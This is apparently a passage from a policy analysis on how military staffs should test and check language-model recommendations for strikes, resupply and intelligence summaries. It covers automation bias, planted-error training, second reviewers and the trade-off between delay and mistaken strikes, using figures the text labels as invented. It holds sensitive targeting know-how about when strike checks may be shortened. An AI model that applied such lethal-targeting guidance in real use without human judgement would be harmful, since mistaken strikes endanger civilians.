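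At two minutes per case, ten officers splitting 750 cases would each need two and a half hours. Covering ten types of case, with 750 cases for each, would take each officer 25 hours, which still fits within the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models. Finding thousands of cases with reliable answers would take much longer, but a unit could reuse most of them to test the next model. The unit would have to keep the cases secret from vendors and replace some regularly, so that neither the model nor the staff could learn the answers.

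The calculation works only if the test resembles the real job, and an enemy that learns what the tool looks for will change its decoys. RUSI therefore argues for continual testing of models and the workflows around them.

### What is the evidence for each working rule?

Tests measure how often the tool and the staff fail. Working rules are meant to make the staff fail less often, but no published trial appears to have tested the four rules below on serving operators using a language model.

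**Operators can write down their own judgement before seeing the model's advice.** This should make it harder to accept the advice without thinking. The aircraft experiments at West Point and in nine countries had every participant do this, so they can't show how much it helps. In medicine, *Stuck on Suggestions* found that pathologists who had made their own estimates still gave up some correct ones on an AI's advice.

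The rule is easy to follow for a single target, because the software can hide its label until the officer has entered one. Nobody could label 50 ranked targets this way in a few minutes, so a staff might apply the rule to a random sample and to any target near civilians. Before reading a summary, an officer could write down which facts would change the decision and then look for them, which would also help expose omissions.

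**Users should know how well the system performed.** Merely claiming that the system had been tested swayed the West Point cadets, even though its advice was random, so a headquarters should give its staff performance figures. "Wrong in 32 percent of urban cases last month" would be more useful than "extensively tested" because an officer could use it to judge when to slow down.

A headquarters could train operators to catch a model's errors by planting wrong recommendations in exercises. Airport X-ray software can do something similar by inserting an image of a fictional weapon into the scan of a real bag and then showing the screener whether they missed it. A headquarters should not plant wrong recommendations in live operations unless the software reliably removes them before anyone can send an order.

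Planted errors also measure how often reviewers miss mistakes. If officers catch 35 out of 50, they miss 30 percent. If the tool is wrong in 2 percent of cases, about 0.6 percent of its recommendations would be wrong and get through. The miss rate could be higher in combat, because people who expect planted errors check more carefully. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, so training shouldn't replace these measurements.

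Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest certifying operators, and think that certification and better interfaces could at least partly reduce automation bias. A certificate would mean more if operators had to catch a minimum share of planted errors to earn it, and had to retake the test when the model changes.

**The rules should require a second reviewer.** The support again comes from medicine and aviation. Two radiologists read each mammogram in many screening programmes, and airline pilots check each other's actions. If two military reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors independently, only 9 percent of errors will get past both. But if the second sees the first one's approval and trusts it, the figure could stay close to 30 percent. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

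The second reviewer should therefore not see the first decision and ideally should look at different evidence. This doubles the staff time per target, so a headquarters would have to save it for cases where a mistake could do serious harm.

### Matching the check to the harm and the time

A sensible scheme would match the checks to how much harm a mistake could do, then decide which checks can wait if time is short. If a mistake could cause serious, irreversible harm, a minimum check is needed regardless of the deadline.

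| Use | With enough time | When time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Background summary | Open the source of every claim that could change a decision | Use it with a visible "unchecked" label |
| Resupply plan | Confirm stocks and routes, and compare alternatives | Confirm the units closest to running out and send the first trucks; correct the rest on the way |
| Strike recommendation | Check a current map, the no-strike list and independent evidence; look for reasons against the strike; add a second reviewer | Keep the map, the no-strike list and one source that the model did not use; drop the second reviewer first |

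A morning summary of enemy activity may need only a light check, because staff can correct it at noon. But if an officer copies a sentence from it into a target file, a mistake in that sentence could kill someone, so the sentence then needs the same check as a strike. The "unchecked" label should be copied along with the text, or the next reader will take the text for established fact.

**The resupply plan.** Suppose an artillery battery reports 120 rounds and fires 80 a day. The software treats this as a day and a half of supply. If the report is 24 hours old, the battery has 40 rounds left, enough for half a day. Calling all 30 units would take too long, but a logistician could call the three with the smallest margins and ask what they have now. Ordinary software can check that the loads fit the trucks and the totals add up.

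A bad supply plan can also get people killed, by leaving a unit without ammunition or sending a convoy down a dangerous road. But staff can still correct much of the plan after the first trucks leave, while they can change little about a missile strike after launch.

The strike on Site E, where a launcher stands beside a clinic, needs the full check. The officer has 40 minutes, enough to open the records, look at a current map and ask for another source, such as an intercepted message. A second officer can assess the site without seeing the model's ranking. If software estimates the harm to the clinic, the commander also needs to know how accurate its past estimates have been. RUSI says the same about any automated assessment of whether a strike would cause excessive civilian harm.

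If the launcher would leave in ten minutes, the officer could skip the second review but not the map or the independent source. If there isn't time even for those, the model's recommendation shouldn't count as evidence that the site is a lawful target. The commander would have to decide under the rules that applied before the headquarters had a model, including those for defending against an imminent attack. A self-imposed deadline, such as striking everything on the first night, would not justify shortening the check.

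Commanders and lawyers should agree on these categories before the operation, because an officer in a hurry has an incentive to rate the harm as low. They could also shorten a check when results justify it. If the tool and its reviewers did well on 750 cases involving radar sites in open desert, such sites might need only one reviewer. This exception would end when the model changed.

### If checks take time and delay also kills

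Hegseth argued for speed by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was talking about weapons in general, and his argument has force because troops who wait two years for a perfect tool have to fight without it in the meantime, and an officer who spends five minutes checking a real launcher may give it time to fire. CSIS adds that Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine, so "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

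The value of a check depends on how often the tool is wrong. The table is based on the assumptions that a five-minute check catches 80 percent of false targets and that 5 percent of real launchers get away during the delay.

| Per 100 recommended targets | 78 are real | 99 are real |
|---|---|---|
| False targets before the check | 22 | 1 |
| Mistaken strikes prevented | About 18 | About 1 |
| Real launchers that get away | About 4 | About 5 |

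When 78 targets are real, the check is worthwhile if an escaped launcher does no more than about four and a half times as much harm as a mistaken strike. When 99 are real, the check is worthwhile only if a mistaken strike does more than about six times as much harm as an escaped launcher. A mistaken strike could do that much more harm beside a school or clinic, but not against an isolated vehicle in the desert. All these inputs are invented, and a real staff would need its own.

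The calculation partly supports Hegseth's side, because a very accurate tool should get a shorter check in some cases. But a commander needs tests to know whether the tool is the 78 percent kind or the 99 percent kind. Most of that testing happens before the launcher appears, so it takes no time during the engagement. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has identified where it fails, and then bypass it, which would also lose the speed the Pentagon wants.

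Another reply, from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, is that if software produces a delivery plan in minutes, staff can use the time saved to act sooner or to review the plan more thoroughly than before. The same should apply to targets that aren't about to move.

Commanders may not spend the time on review, though. The same two authors warn that leaders who see the software work may underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgements still need. A headquarters could guard against this by deciding beforehand how many minutes and reviewers each kind of target gets. If staff ran short, it would then have to approve fewer targets a day rather than check each one less thoroughly.
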